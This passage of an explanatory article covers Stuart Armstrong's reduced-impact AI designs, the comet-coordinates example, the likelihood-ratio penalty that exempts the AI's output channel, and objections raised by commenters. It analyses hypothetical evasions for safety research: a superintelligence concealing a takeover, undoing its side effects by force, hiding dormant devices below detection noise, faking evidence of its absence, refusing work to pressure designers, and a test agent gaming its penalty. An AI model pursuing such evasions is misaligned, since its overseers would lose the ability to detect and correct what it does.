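# Armstrong's reduced-impact AI with no back channels

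## What problem was Armstrong trying to solve?

Reduced impact, or low impact, is a property that some AI safety researchers have tried to build into the goals of very capable AI systems. An AI has it if the future turns out much as it would have if nobody had switched the AI on. Much of the early work came from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who wrote up several designs from 2012 onwards. In November 2013 he posted one of them, *Reduced impact AI: no back channels*, on the forum LessWrong. This design allows the AI to influence the future only through its output channel, which could be as simple as the signal on one wire. A back channel is any other route of influence, and the design aims to leave the AI with no motive to use one.

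In the post's scenario, a comet is heading for Earth. The world's governments have together built a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise the comet, but they lack the data to aim it, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI has the crude goal "save all humans" and is not seriously contained, so it can move about and act as it likes. Armstrong wanted this AI to hand over the coordinates, switch itself off and do nothing else.

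The difficulty is getting an AI to do its task and nothing else. A system that maximises a goal takes whichever available action scores highest, and when the system is weak, that tends to be something its designers had in mind. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the goal "make paperclips". A weak AI with this goal improves a production line. A very powerful one could seize the Earth's resources for mass production and then start on the other planets, because that yields more paperclips. An AI told to filter spam could likewise succeed by shutting down the internet, and one told to cure a woman's cancer could succeed by killing her, since the cancer cells would die too. The goal "save all humans" has the same problem. Providing the coordinates deals with one comet, while controlling the planet would also help against every other threat to human life.

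One response is to build an oracle, an AI meant to act on the world only by answering questions. This limits how the AI can act but doesn't change its goal. If people act on its answers, an AI that cares about the outcome can choose an answer for its effect on what they do. A commenter on Armstrong's February 2013 post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* recalled the story of King Croesus, who asked the oracle whether to attack the Persians and heard that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. In the comet case, the AI's answer is only a few numbers, but they are used to aim a giant laser.

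Another response is to repair the goal: make paperclips, and don't kill anyone, and don't imprison anyone, and don't reduce anyone's happiness or freedom. As the AI grows more powerful it can affect more things, so the list has to grow too. What Armstrong and Levinstein call the "Friendly AI" approach tries to specify these conditions in as much detail as possible, and other researchers hope that an AI can learn them from feedback. Reduced impact skips the list. The AI keeps its simple goal and pays a penalty for changing the world, whatever the change. In their notation it maximises

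U = u − μR,

where u is the score for the goal, R is the penalty function and μ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. They put a ceiling on u and none on R, so that no amount of success can buy an unlimited amount of disruption.

Reducing an AI's impact is attractive because it doesn't require a theory of human values first. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the 2012 post that began the series, says the aim is to gain time to correct errors and perfect security, and perhaps to work up from a badly designed AI to one that shares human values. Armstrong did not present it as a permanent substitute for a theory of those values. The post also introduces the idea behind all the later formulas. If a ruthless maximiser is loose, its goal is the most important fact to know about the future. Similarly, a person playing the chess computer Deep Blue knows little about the coming moves but knows who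 will win. If an AI's impact is small, knowing its goal, or even that it exists, should hardly improve anyone's predictions.

### Giving "never switched on" a meaning

Penalizing an AI for changing the world requires another world for comparison, and the natural choice is one in which the AI never ran. This counterfactual must depart from actual events at some point, and a running AI that has to reason about its own absence needs to know where. Perhaps the engineers changed their minds, or the funding fell through. Each version brings other differences besides the AI's absence, so the AI would be measuring its impact against an arbitrary baseline.

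Armstrong's solution was to make the AI's activation depend on a chance physical event. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the signal's arrival X and its failure to arrive ¬X. Both are ordinary physical events, and the two histories are identical until one of them occurs. "The AI was on" now means X, "the AI was never on" means ¬X, and the AI can estimate the probability of any future event under each.

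The builders can make the chance of failure as small as they like, because the probability of an event given ¬X does not depend on how likely ¬X was. The chance cannot be zero, because conditioning on an impossible event has no defined result. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if the signal did fail, the engineers would probably just press the button again, and the AI would soon exist in the world that was meant to be without it. They thought other techniques could deal with this.

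Armstrong had used random events in AI designs before his work on reduced impact. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagined an AI wired to explosives whose detonator depends on a random event, ideally a quantum measurement. He grouped all possible worlds that share the same history up to that event, split each group by the outcome, and adjusted the AI's goal so that both halves are worth the same on average. The AI then has nothing to gain from tampering with the detonator. In the comments under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a post on the same idea, Armstrong suggested sending an oracle's answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of deleting them before anyone reads them. That suggestion reappeared in the oracle designs of 2016 and 2017. The work on reduced impact also uses a random event, but to compare the futures that follow from its two outcomes rather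 than to make the outcomes equally valuable to the AI.

### The master and the disciple

In the 2012 post, a superintelligent "master" AI can take only one action, which is to write the source code for a "disciple" AI that will go out and do the work. The code travels along a wire, where a chance event either lets it through unchanged (X=1) or erases it (X=0). Armstrong wanted X=1 to be highly probable. The master's goal counts paperclips only up to a thousand, and the disciple has free use of an open factory. The master exists in both cases, so it doesn't have to imagine its own absence and only has to compare a future with the disciple to a future without it.

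An obvious penalty would take each possible world, ask how probable it is if X=1 and if X=0, and add up the differences. This fails, because a complete description of a world says whether the disciple is in it, so almost every world is close to impossible on one side of the comparison. Even the most harmless disciple would incur a large penalty. Armstrong therefore looked for looser comparisons and ended with four intuitions about what an AI of reduced impact leaves alone:

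- Worlds that are similar in other respects should be about equally likely whether or not the disciple was built.
- Uncertainty about the future should have the same overall shape in both cases, with a similar spread and similar peaks.
- Learning whether the disciple was built should matter less than the rest of what is known about the world.
- The facts now known should keep their importance relative to one another.

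Armstrong proposed applying the first of these by sorting worlds according to a huge number of measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses, and treating worlds with matching readings as the same. The last intuition is the least familiar, and the post explains it with an example. In an ordinary year, the name of the next US president matters more than the fact that some intricate pattern of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If a superintelligence plans to take over within the year, the order reverses, because nobody will live to see the election and the AI can use the weakness. An AI trying to take over would have to succeed using only facts that were going to matter anyway, and in the right proportions.

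Armstrong's proposal was not a finished formula. The post's full title ends in "help needed", and he said there was no clear way yet to measure how important a piece of information is.

### The box and the antimatter

*Domesticating reduced impact AIs* turned the idea into one worked example. Armstrong called the example unrealistic and wanted to know whether it was coherent at all. The master and the disciple now share a box with machinery and tools capable of making paperclips or conquering the universe. After an hour, an antimatter bomb destroys everything inside. A large cloud of antimatter gas moves chaotically around the box.

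The cloud is meant to scramble small traces of what was in the box. To work out from the later state of the world whether a paperclip had once existed there, the AI would have to run a chaotic process backwards in exact detail, and the design relies on it being unable to do so. The cloud is not meant to confine the AI, which Armstrong assumed could get through it at any time.

The procedure runs as follows. The master has no manipulators and can only write code. At thirty minutes a random process gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. On a 1 the code is copied into the disciple, which starts up unless the code is empty; on a 0 nothing happens. The penalty looks only at the period after the explosion, for instance everything from two hours after the start. This disposes of the difficulty from 2012, since two worlds with different pasts inside the box can share the same future outside it. For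 each possible future the AI takes the difference

|P(future given X=1) − P(future given X=0)|

and R is the sum of these differences over all possible futures, with whatever weights the designers choose. The goal score U is 1 if the disciple makes at least one paperclip and 0 if it makes none, and the master writes the code that maximises U − R. Armstrong sorted its choices into three kinds.

| What the disciple does | Goal score U | Penalty R |
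|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a paperclip or two and little else | close to 1 | close to 0 |
| Optimises the universe | very close to 1 | very high, Armstrong hoped |

Taking over the universe scores slightly higher on the goal than making one paperclip, even though the goal requires only one, because extra paperclips make it more certain that at least one exists. The penalty, R, must outweigh this small advantage, and it easily can. If every future carries equal weight, R ranges from 0, when X makes no difference to the probabilities, to 2, when no future is possible under both outcomes. A takeover would bring R close to 2 and the total to about −1. Doing nothing totals 0 and quietly making one paperclip totals nearly 1, so the master writes code to do the latter.

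The calculation depends on the AI being unable to predict the paperclip's chaotic effects. If it can predict them even slightly, R rises and doing nothing looks better by comparison. Armstrong counted this as a safety feature, because an AI cleverer than its builders expected would become more passive. But it is also a warning, because the designers would have to weight R so that the AI only just chooses to act.

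### A useful result leaves traces

The example works because nobody gets the paperclip, since the bomb destroys it and no one watches it being made. A commenter under *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* complained that a cloud able to screen out the paperclip's effects would also keep anyone from using it. Armstrong had deliberately left this problem unsolved, and a note added to the post says that getting useful work out of the AI is the next step.

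Another commenter described the conflict between the AI's goal score and its penalty for impact. People build an AI to make something because they want it, so having it will change what they do. Achieving the goal, which gives a score of 1, therefore brings a large penalty, while doing nothing brings none, so the AI does nothing useful.

The form of the penalty makes this worse, because R measures how well the AI can tell the two futures apart, not how much anyone would mind the difference. In the comments, Armstrong rejected the suggestion that a discreet takeover might count as a smaller change than a blatant one. He argued that the AI can tell either from a world in which it did nothing, so both receive the same penalty. But the same argument applies to a paperclip that survives on somebody's desk. If the AI can foresee that people will find it, and that they would otherwise have found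 nothing, the two sets of futures barely overlap and R again approaches 2, so a strict penalty of this kind does not distinguish welcome changes from catastrophic ones.

Armstrong had seen part of the problem in 2012. In a post that year, he set aside the social effects of a first successful reduced-impact AI and suggested that committing to a million such experiments might make any single run less momentous. By November 2013 he was writing that an AI could have "a massive effect just by existing and answering a single question correctly", since people would rush to build more AIs and write philosophical papers about them. In the comet case, the answer also decides whether the planet stays habitable. Because there is only one comet, there would be no similar runs to make this one less momentous.

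Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a penalty weight, μ, so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it step by step until the AI does something useful. Nobody knows the right value, so after a million harmless steps, the next might skip useful behaviour and make the AI dangerous. They also think there may be no setting that makes the AI both safe and useful. News that the AI had done anything at all could spread and affect economic policy or the later development of AI, in which case every setting would give either an idle AI or one with a large impact.

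Armstrong kept working on this conflict after 2013. *High impact from low impact* (2015) describes a laser aimed at an approaching asteroid by two AIs. Each AI supplies one coordinate and is made to assume that the other's signal will be scrambled. Each therefore expects the laser to miss and concludes that giving the correct coordinate will change little, but the two coordinates together let the laser hit the asteroid. The November 2013 solution needs only one AI. That solution exempts the effects of the message on the output channel from the penalty and keeps the penalty for every other trace the AI might leave.

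## How does the 2013 design work?

Armstrong introduces the central test of *Reduced impact AI* with a person, Mr. Y. If investigators come back in 50 years, search the whole world and the surrounding solar system, feed everything into the best available computers, and find no evidence for or against Mr. Y's existence, then he had very little impact. The AI has to pass the same test, so it should act so that nobody in 50 years could tell whether it had ever run. Armstrong and Levinstein later used the example of a nineteenth-century Londoner who has no surviving record.

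Human investigators would be poor judges of a superintelligent AI's effects, because it might hide them or leave nobody alive to look. Armstrong therefore has the AI estimate what a much more capable version of itself would conclude from the evidence. Nobody has to build that version or carry out the search.

### The examiner and the evidence

The AI contains a module, P′, for reasoning about probabilities, which has the limits of any real computer. P is an idealised version of P′ with almost unlimited memory and time. The symbol 𝔼′ stands for an expected value calculated by P′, which is an average over possible futures weighted by their probability.

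The AI makes its decisions with P′, but the penalty depends on what P would conclude. P′ therefore has to estimate the answers of a far more powerful reasoner, which it can't look up. Armstrong required only sensible estimates, such as whether P would be less uncertain about some question or how much better P would do at some task. Similarly, someone who can't multiply two thirty-digit numbers in her head still knows roughly how large a calculator's answer will be.

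*Logical Induction* (2016) later supplied some theory for this kind of estimate. It gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to what a known computation will output before the computation has finished. It treats the probabilities as market prices, and no trading strategy that runs in a reasonable time can exploit them. That result concerns statements of formal logic. Estimating what P would infer from the state of the solar system is much harder, and Armstrong assumed that P′ could do it.

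The evidence comes from a slice of the future about one metre thick, made up of every point 50 years ahead as measured by a clock that drifts there freely. Nothing can get from today to a point 60 years ahead without crossing this slice, so any effect the AI has on the more distant future must pass through it. Armstrong set aside complications such as black holes. He used S for all the information in the slice, meaning the position and velocity of every particle, each with some error.

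The design needs the errors in P's data. The post assumes classical physics, in which a complete and exact description of the world at one time determines everything that came before. With perfect data, P could run the laws of physics backwards and discover whether the AI had been on, however little it had done. Armstrong thought a little noise would blur small differences enough to hide what happened in one room, while a conquered planet would remain obvious.

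P weighs this evidence with a likelihood ratio:

P(S | the AI existed) / P(S | the AI never existed)

The vertical bar means "given". A ratio of 1 means the slice fits both histories equally well. A ratio of 1,000 means the slice's contents were a thousand times more probable if the AI existed.

### Switching on in private

Armstrong made the two histories precise using a chance event X, which occurs if the signal that starts the AI works. The signal has a tiny chance of failing. B is background knowledge about the world before that moment. "The AI existed" becomes "X and B", and "the AI never existed" becomes "¬X and B". He also banned the AI from anthropic reasoning, here meaning treating its own existence as evidence. A running AI that reasoned this way would conclude that ¬X was impossible and have nothing to compare itself with.

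The AI starts in a private room because, if journalists watched it start up, their reports would still exist in 50 years and it could never pass the test. After an hour, the setup overwrites the AI's mind and shakes the room vigorously, which serves the same purpose as the bomb and antimatter in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. Like the antimatter, the room is only there to make it possible for the AI to leave behind the same future as if it had never run, not to confine it.

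The AI doesn't know what S will contain, so the penalty is an expected value:

𝔼′[ P(S|X,B) / P(S|¬X,B) ]

This is the AI's best current estimate of the ratio that P would calculate if it had all the data from the slice. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that any such scheme needs a default world for comparison, a measure of difference and a model for making predictions. In Armstrong's design, ¬X defines the default world, the likelihood ratio measures the difference, and P and P′ make the predictions.

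The contents of S depend on the AI's action, so Armstrong wrote Sᵃ for the data that follow from action a. An AI with no other aim would pick the action with the lowest expected ratio and so imitate its own absence, which Armstrong called "a very complicated way of doing nothing".

To get any work done, the AI also needs a goal. Armstrong gave it a goal score U between 0 and 1 and a weight λ for the penalty, and the AI chooses the action a that maximises

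𝔼′[U | a] − λ 𝔼′[ P(Sᵃ|X,B) / P(Sᵃ|¬X,B) | a ]

This version still does nothing for most purposes, because complete success adds at most 1 to the AI's score, while a clear trace of its existence can multiply the penalty by thousands or millions. Adjusting λ has the same problem as adjusting μ, since nobody knows whether a safe and useful value exists.

Another problem arises when the AI's task is to prevent something. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested penalties that compare the world with one in which the agent does nothing. In one of their small simulated worlds, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty counted the intact vase as a side effect. The agent collected its reward and then put the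 vase back on the belt. Similarly, an AI that had saved the Earth from a comet and secured its goal score would have a motive to make the planet look, by year 50, as though the comet had hit.

Comparison with inaction is still the usual approach in research on side effects, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). Armstrong also kept it, but changed what the two worlds being compared have in common.

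### Exempting the message

Call the information on the output channel O. Armstrong put O into both halves of the ratio:

P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,O,B)

P now takes the message as known and considers whether the slice holds any further sign of the AI. Suppose that the slice still contains a record of the message. Leaving out B for brevity, the rules of probability then split the original ratio into two factors:

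P(S|X) / P(S|¬X) = [ P(O|X) / P(O|¬X) ] × [ P(S|X,O) / P(S|¬X,O) ]

The left-hand factor is the evidence from the message itself, and the right-hand factor is the evidence from everything else. The new penalty keeps only the right-hand factor.

An AI that is off can't send a message, so Armstrong had to explain what "¬X and O" could mean. In his setup, if the signal fails, the output wire connects to an excited, noisy gas, and random fluctuations in the gas's pressure produce a message. The result will nearly always be gibberish, but it has some chance of matching any given message, including the one the AI would have sent, so the probability is defined. If the coordinates take up 40 bits, for instance, the chance of a match is about one in a trillion. Receiving correct coordinates is therefore overwhelming evidence that the AI was on, but the penalty leaves out the factor that contains all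 of that evidence.

Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, found a flaw in this. Suppose someone knows that the signal failed and then sees a coherent, useful message arrive on the wire. They would reasonably conclude that the AI started in some other way, perhaps because a cosmic ray triggered it. Even if a cosmic ray had only one chance in 10⁵⁰ of doing so, that would be far more likely than a gas producing a 100-byte message by chance, at about one in 10²⁴¹. "¬X and O" would then describe a world that probably contains the AI. The AI would be comparing itself with another running copy, so a takeover might not raise the penalty.

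Armstrong's correction was to replace O in the denominator with Õ, which stands for the same message typed by the gas and by nothing else. The full rule is to choose the action a that maximises

𝔼′[U | a] − λ 𝔼′[ P(Sᵃ|X,Oᵃ,B) / P(Sᵃ|¬X,Õᵃ,B) | a ]

Armstrong and Levinstein also use a random message generator, but they write O in both places and so leave this correction out.

In the comparison world, people receive the same coordinates from the same wire and have no reason to doubt that the AI sent them. They aim the laser, and they may also react to the news that a powerful AI works. These reactions happen in both worlds, so they add nothing to the ratio, and the AI's penalty is no larger for a coherent message than for silence. The design does not erase the message, so people can read it and act on it.

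Õ may not fully settle the matter. A commenter under the post argued that an AI told that gas had typed a long, coherent message would look for a reason. It might decide that aliens had manipulated the gas as a prank or that it was living in a simulation, since either is more likely than one chance in 10²⁴¹. It would then be minimising its impact on a world very different from the real one. The commenter suggested asking for one bit at a time, because a gas that types a single correct bit needs no explanation. In a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the general problem that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs.

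### The comet in numbers

A simplified example shows what the output channel changes. The slice contains a single fact, whether the laser destroyed the comet. With the AI off, the gas produces random coordinates, and the probability that the laser destroys the comet is 10⁻⁶. With the AI on, the probability is 0.99 rather than 1 because the laser might malfunction.

Take the penalty without the output channel first. If the AI is on and the laser succeeds, the ratio is 0.99/10⁻⁶, or 990,000. If the laser fails, the ratio is 0.01/0.999999, or about 0.01. The expected ratio is

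0.99 × 990,000 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 980,000

Sending the coordinates raises the goal score by about 0.99, so the AI will send them only if λ is below roughly one in a million, and otherwise it will let the comet hit.

With the output channel added, the comparison is with a world in which the gas happened to type the same correct coordinates. The laser also destroys the comet with probability 0.99 in that world, so the ratio is 0.99/0.99 if the laser succeeds and 0.01/0.01 if it fails, and the expected ratio is exactly 1. Staying silent also gives a ratio of 1, so the penalty is the same either way and the AI sends the coordinates whatever the value of λ.

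Suppose instead that the AI sends the coordinates, escapes from the room and remakes the Earth to protect humans from every other danger. Suppose also that such an Earth has a one-in-a-trillion chance of arising when the gas types the coordinates and the AI is off. If the AI is sure to succeed, the expected ratio is about a trillion. Even a plan with a 1% chance of success adds 0.01 × (0.01/10⁻¹²), or 100 million, to the expected ratio. The AI would gain little by escaping, because the coordinates alone already bring its goal score to 0.99.

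Under the February 2013 design, which had no output channel, saving the Earth would already have incurred a penalty of 1.98 out of a possible 2.

### Why the expected ratio is never below 1

The ratio that the AI minimises can fall below 1. A ratio of 0.01 would mean strong evidence that the AI had never run. An AI might therefore try to get a lower ratio than it would by doing nothing, by planting false evidence of its own absence. The post doesn't address this strategy, but a short calculation shows that it fails if the AI forecasts correctly.

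Write p(s) for the probability that the slice has contents s when the AI is on, and q(s) for the probability when it is off. In the full design, both also take the message as given. If the AI is on, contents s turn up with probability p(s) and produce the ratio p(s)/q(s), so the expected ratio is

Σ p(s) × p(s)/q(s) = Σ p(s)²/q(s)

Replace p with q + (p − q) and expand the square:

Σ p²/q = Σ q + 2 Σ (p − q) + Σ (p − q)²/q = 1 + Σ (p − q)²/q

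The middle term vanishes because p and q each sum to 1. The last term is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree everywhere. The lowest possible expected ratio is therefore 1, and the AI reaches it only by making every possible slice as probable as it would have been with the AI off. Planting evidence of its absence would make some slices too probable and raise the penalty.

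A low value also limits what any future investigator could find out. An investigator can wrongly conclude that the AI ran or wrongly conclude that it didn't, and the probabilities of these two errors add up to 1 for someone who guesses without looking at the evidence. *Tight Lower Bound for Linear Sketches of Moments* (2013), a computer science paper, cites an inequality that relates the chi-squared divergence to the lowest total any test can achieve. If the expected ratio is 1.02, that total is above 0.9, so even P could do little better than guess.

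One of the calculation's two conditions is that the AI must average over futures in which it is on. If it averages over futures in which it is off, the expected ratio is Σ q × p/q = Σ p = 1, whatever the AI does, and the penalty has no effect. Armstrong's formula averages given the AI's action a, which should meet this condition, since the AI can act only if X happened. *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (Okada, 2026) sets out the general identities behind this condition, including one that goes back to Alan Turing.

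P′ must also forecast accurately. Suppose the slice can come out red or blue, with equal probability if the AI is off. An action makes red 90% likely, but the AI mistakenly predicts that it makes blue 90% likely. P would calculate a ratio of 1.8 for red and 0.2 for blue. The true expected ratio is 1.64, but the AI's own estimate is 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.36. So the AI would prefer this action to doing nothing, and would leave evidence of its existence while trying to hide it.

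Armstrong and Levinstein guard against part of this by checking the ratio in both directions, so that strong evidence of the AI's absence also counts as detection. They also worry that P might always detect the AI if it could study the entire slice, so they give P a growing random sample of the data and record how large a share it needs before either ratio is expected to exceed 10. An AI that has optimised the world leaves traces everywhere, so P needs only a small share to detect it.

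Armstrong (2014), in *Reduced impact in practice*, set a limit on how much evidence a harmless AI may leave by comparing it with a simple program, an idea he had developed with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The program calculates the digits of the number e in a shielded room, and someone deletes it soon afterwards. The AI runs in a similar room. It counts as having reduced impact if a superintelligence sampling random data 50 years later would need as much data to reach 90-to-1 odds that the AI had run as to reach the same odds for the program. This version does not consider the output channel. Armstrong also pointed out a loophole. The AI could take over, find out whether the program had run and spread the news across the universe, making both equally easy to detect. He suggested counting only evidence for the program that was not also evidence for the AI.

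### What else could go on the channel

In the 2013 post, Armstrong also considers changing what the channel carries. People normally learn from a message both what it says and that the AI exists and works. The builders could allow the second effect separately by putting a camera feed from the room on the channel, although Armstrong warned that filming the AI would not be safe. The penalty would then treat both the footage and the answer as known, and cover only what the rest of the future revealed. With good enough models of physics, the builders could even let a person watch and treat that person's optic nerve as part of the channel.

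Some useful work needs no channel. Armstrong imagined an AI that wants paperclips, in a room with a constant stream of paperclips going in and out. If nobody keeps careful count, the AI can add a few and nobody will be able to tell 50 years later. He hoped to go through the AI's outputs in this way and remove from the channel any that would have little impact anyway, so that the exemption covered less.

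Armstrong also considered penalizing the AI for its influence through O, at a lower rate than for its other effects. He put these refinements off until he was convinced that the basic setup worked, and he expected the formula to need changes before it could allow an AI to improve itself. As the design stands, the AI receives no penalty for what its message does to the world, however large the effect. Armstrong concluded that he had mainly built a "no back channels for action" AI rather than a reduced-impact one.

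## Would the penalty stop the AI acting by other routes?

The 2013 design exempts the message from the penalty, so its safety depends on the penalty stopping the AI from acting by any other route. Commenters on Armstrong's posts looked for routes the penalty would miss, and several thought the AI would use force to hide its influence.

### Hiding by force

In the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI that pays a large penalty for changing the world has a reason to control the world, so that it can cancel its own side effects. In his example, someone asks an oracle whether a certain computer program ever stops running, and it correctly answers yes. The person reading the answer sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles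 a hurricane.

Christiano gave two replies. One was that the AI can always do nothing and its goal score can't exceed 1, so it has no reason to accept a plan with a penalty above 1. The designers then only have to make sure that the penalty for a takeover is at least that large.

The other reply was that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. A sneeze can decide whether a hurricane happens without changing how likely the AI thinks one is. Christiano gave the example of a hurricane that occurs if an odd number of a million small events occur. Changing one event always changes the outcome, but if any of the others is a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane stays at 50%. Even if the AI is 99% sure of each of 1,000 independent events, changing one more shifts its estimate by less than two parts in a billion.

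Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They still count the AI's impact as low, because so many other small things could have swung the result.

Another commenter on the 2012 post replied to Christiano with an example of an effect that the AI could predict. In the example, the oracle's "yes" amounts to the proof of a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer would only show how important the question was, so the oracle takes drastic action. Yudkowsky agreed that a single predictable case was enough. In his version, the answer causes a researcher to leave their partner, and the oracle goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

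The output channel, which Armstrong added the following year, deals with these cases. In the comparison world, the gas types the same "yes", so the researcher also leaves their partner in that world. Reuniting the couple would make the real world less like the comparison world and raise the penalty. The AI has a motive to cancel only effects that don't come from its message, such as the heat and radio noise from its circuits, and chaos tends to scramble those effects.

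But the argument from chaos is weaker in the 2013 design, because the penalty there is an estimate of what P, a near-perfect reasoner, would conclude. *The mathematics of reduced impact* had warned about a similar problem. An AI may know that switching it on will move a hurricane without knowing where. Its forecasts for each place are then the same under X and ¬X, yet it can be sure that a perfect calculation would find a large difference. With enough information P could find that difference too, so the design relies on gaps in what P knows. P has only the background B and a noisy slice, and if these leave out enough detail, P can't tell which hurricane belongs to which history either.

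A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* described a "cover-up AI", which makes its paperclip and then carefully takes over the universe so that nobody finds out. Armstrong replied that the AI could distinguish even a discreet takeover from doing nothing. That reply doesn't apply to the November 2013 design, where the AI escapes the penalty if P finds nothing in the slice at year 50.

One commenter therefore suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to return all the materials, recreate 49 years of art and engineering, and make new people with false memories. It would also have to deal with the light that had already left the Earth. If we ignore gravity, light that leaves one year after the AI starts crosses the slice about 1,250 light-years away, and nothing can catch it. The AI could surround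 the solar system with mirrors in advance, but then it would have to hide the mirrors and explain the missing material. Armstrong also suggested giving P more precise data further from Earth, where a local clean-up would not reach.

The commenter replied that the AI also chooses the message. It could send coordinates that make the laser break the comet into a dense cloud of dust, hiding the Earth for 49 years. The same coordinates would produce the same cloud in the comparison world, so the cloud would add nothing to the penalty. Armstrong said he would have to consider this further. The AI would still have to rebuild the Earth, but the light from it would no longer be a problem.

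An easier plan for the AI is to leave behind something too small for P to detect, which starts growing after year 50. The commenter proposed a second slice at year 60, and Armstrong suggested covering the whole decade from year 50 to year 60. P would then detect a device that grew during those years, but not one that stayed dormant until year 61. A dormant device seems a more serious threat than the rebuilt Earth, because it only has to stay below the noise in one place, whereas the AI would have to get every detail of the Earth right.

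### How much noise?

The slice needs enough noise that P can't always tell the AI has run, even if it sat still for its hour, but not so much that an AI could hide a takeover. Armstrong didn't think the amount had to be exact. He expected an AI spreading across the universe to be obvious through a great deal of noise, if only because people would have recorded it and broadcast messages about it. If the designers chose too little noise, he thought the AI would do nothing.

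That last step assumes that doing nothing is harder to detect than doing something. If P would be completely certain either way, the expected ratio is infinite for every action, so the formula gives the AI no reason to prefer inaction.

Armstrong's 2014 comparison with a program that calculates the digits of e helps because it drops the requirement that the AI leave no evidence, since even the program gives off some radiation. The test is how quickly the evidence builds up. If each randomly sampled item doubles the odds that a machine was on, seven items are enough to pass 90 to 1, but if each raises the odds by only 0.1%, it takes about 4,500. An AI that had filled the universe with paperclips would fail quickly, since planets would be short of unprocessed iron and light would carry images of the factories.

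In one loophole, the AI takes over and advertises the program's existence everywhere. Armstrong's remedy for this also looks sound, because any news the AI spreads about the program is evidence of the AI's existence as well.

However, random sampling measures how widely the AI's effects have spread, and a small effect can be very dangerous. A random sample would probably miss a dormant device buried in a desert, because almost none of the data would be about it.

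Armstrong and Levinstein turn the sampling idea into a penalty, but their formula has the wrong sign. R is the share of the slice that P needs in order to detect the AI, so it is close to 0 if the AI takes over and much larger if it does little. Since the AI maximises u − μR, it does better by being easy to detect.

Suppose P needs a billionth of the data to detect a takeover and half of the data to detect a quiet AI. With μ = 1, the penalty is a billionth of a point for the takeover and half a point for staying quiet. Replacing R with 1/R would correct this, because the penalties would become a billion and 2. It would also restore the unlimited penalty that the paper requires elsewhere, since R is a share of the data and can never be more than 1.

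### A message too unlikely to be noise

The chance that the gas types a one-kilobyte message is 1 in 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10⁻²⁴⁶⁶, so the AI may consider almost any other explanation more likely, such as aliens or a simulation.

The commenter who raised this problem said that an AI might, for example, decide that the comparison world is a simulation of its immediate surroundings, and so expect no penalty for destroying everything else. Or it might expect whoever controlled the gas to undo any damage. The commenter suggested specifying that the gas typed the message for no systematic reason, but didn't know how to make that precise.

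Short answers, such as the 40 bits of comet coordinates, need much less explaining. Splitting a long answer among several AIs is riskier than it looks because, as another commenter pointed out, the AIs might coordinate their parts.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the comparison world less strange by putting a chatbot or a person in the box to answer if the AI stays off. A coherent message would then no longer be surprising. On its own, this would only motivate the AI to imitate the chatbot, so they propose calculating P given an announcement that the advice worked, instead of given the message itself.

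In their example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random process picks one. The announcement is that the chosen stock outperformed all the others. Without the AI, this has a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is unusual but not bizarre. The AI's advice makes a result that could have happened anyway much more likely. They warn against making the announcement the AI's goal, since the AI might then arrange for the announcement to be made even if the stock hadn't outperformed the others.

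This is a better answer than the one-bit questions, at least where success is easy to recognise. In the comet example, random coordinates have a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the comet, which is a million times the chance of typing one exact 40-bit message at random. It also narrows the exemption, because any effect of the message beyond the announced success now counts towards the penalty.

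### Setting the weight

Lowering the penalty's weight, λ, step by step could take the AI straight from inaction to danger, but the output channel makes this much less of a worry. Suppose that sending the comet coordinates leaves a few extra traces and raises the expected ratio from 1 to 1.001. The AI gains 0.99 on its goal score by sending them, so it will do so for any λ below 990. A takeover that is certain to succeed adds at most another 0.01 and, with the figures used earlier, raises the ratio to about a trillion, so any λ above 10⁻¹⁴ deters it. The designers can choose a value well between 10⁻¹⁴ and 990 and leave it there. They would have no such range if the useful work had to leave obvious traces outside the channel.

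Lowering λ step by step would also give the AI an opportunity to weaken the penalty by refusing to work. An AI that refuses at one setting may expect the designers to lower λ for the next version, and to keep lowering it until the penalty hardly matters. A commenter compared this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* also mentions this danger, calling it "deliberate inaction".

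The penalty would not discourage the AI from staying silent to influence its designers, because silence on the wire is also an output and the effects of outputs are exempt. Armstrong hoped to prevent this with methods he was developing to stop AIs from cooperating with other AIs they never meet. Fixing λ in advance is simpler, and the comet example allows a wide range of values for it.

### What the builders have to get right

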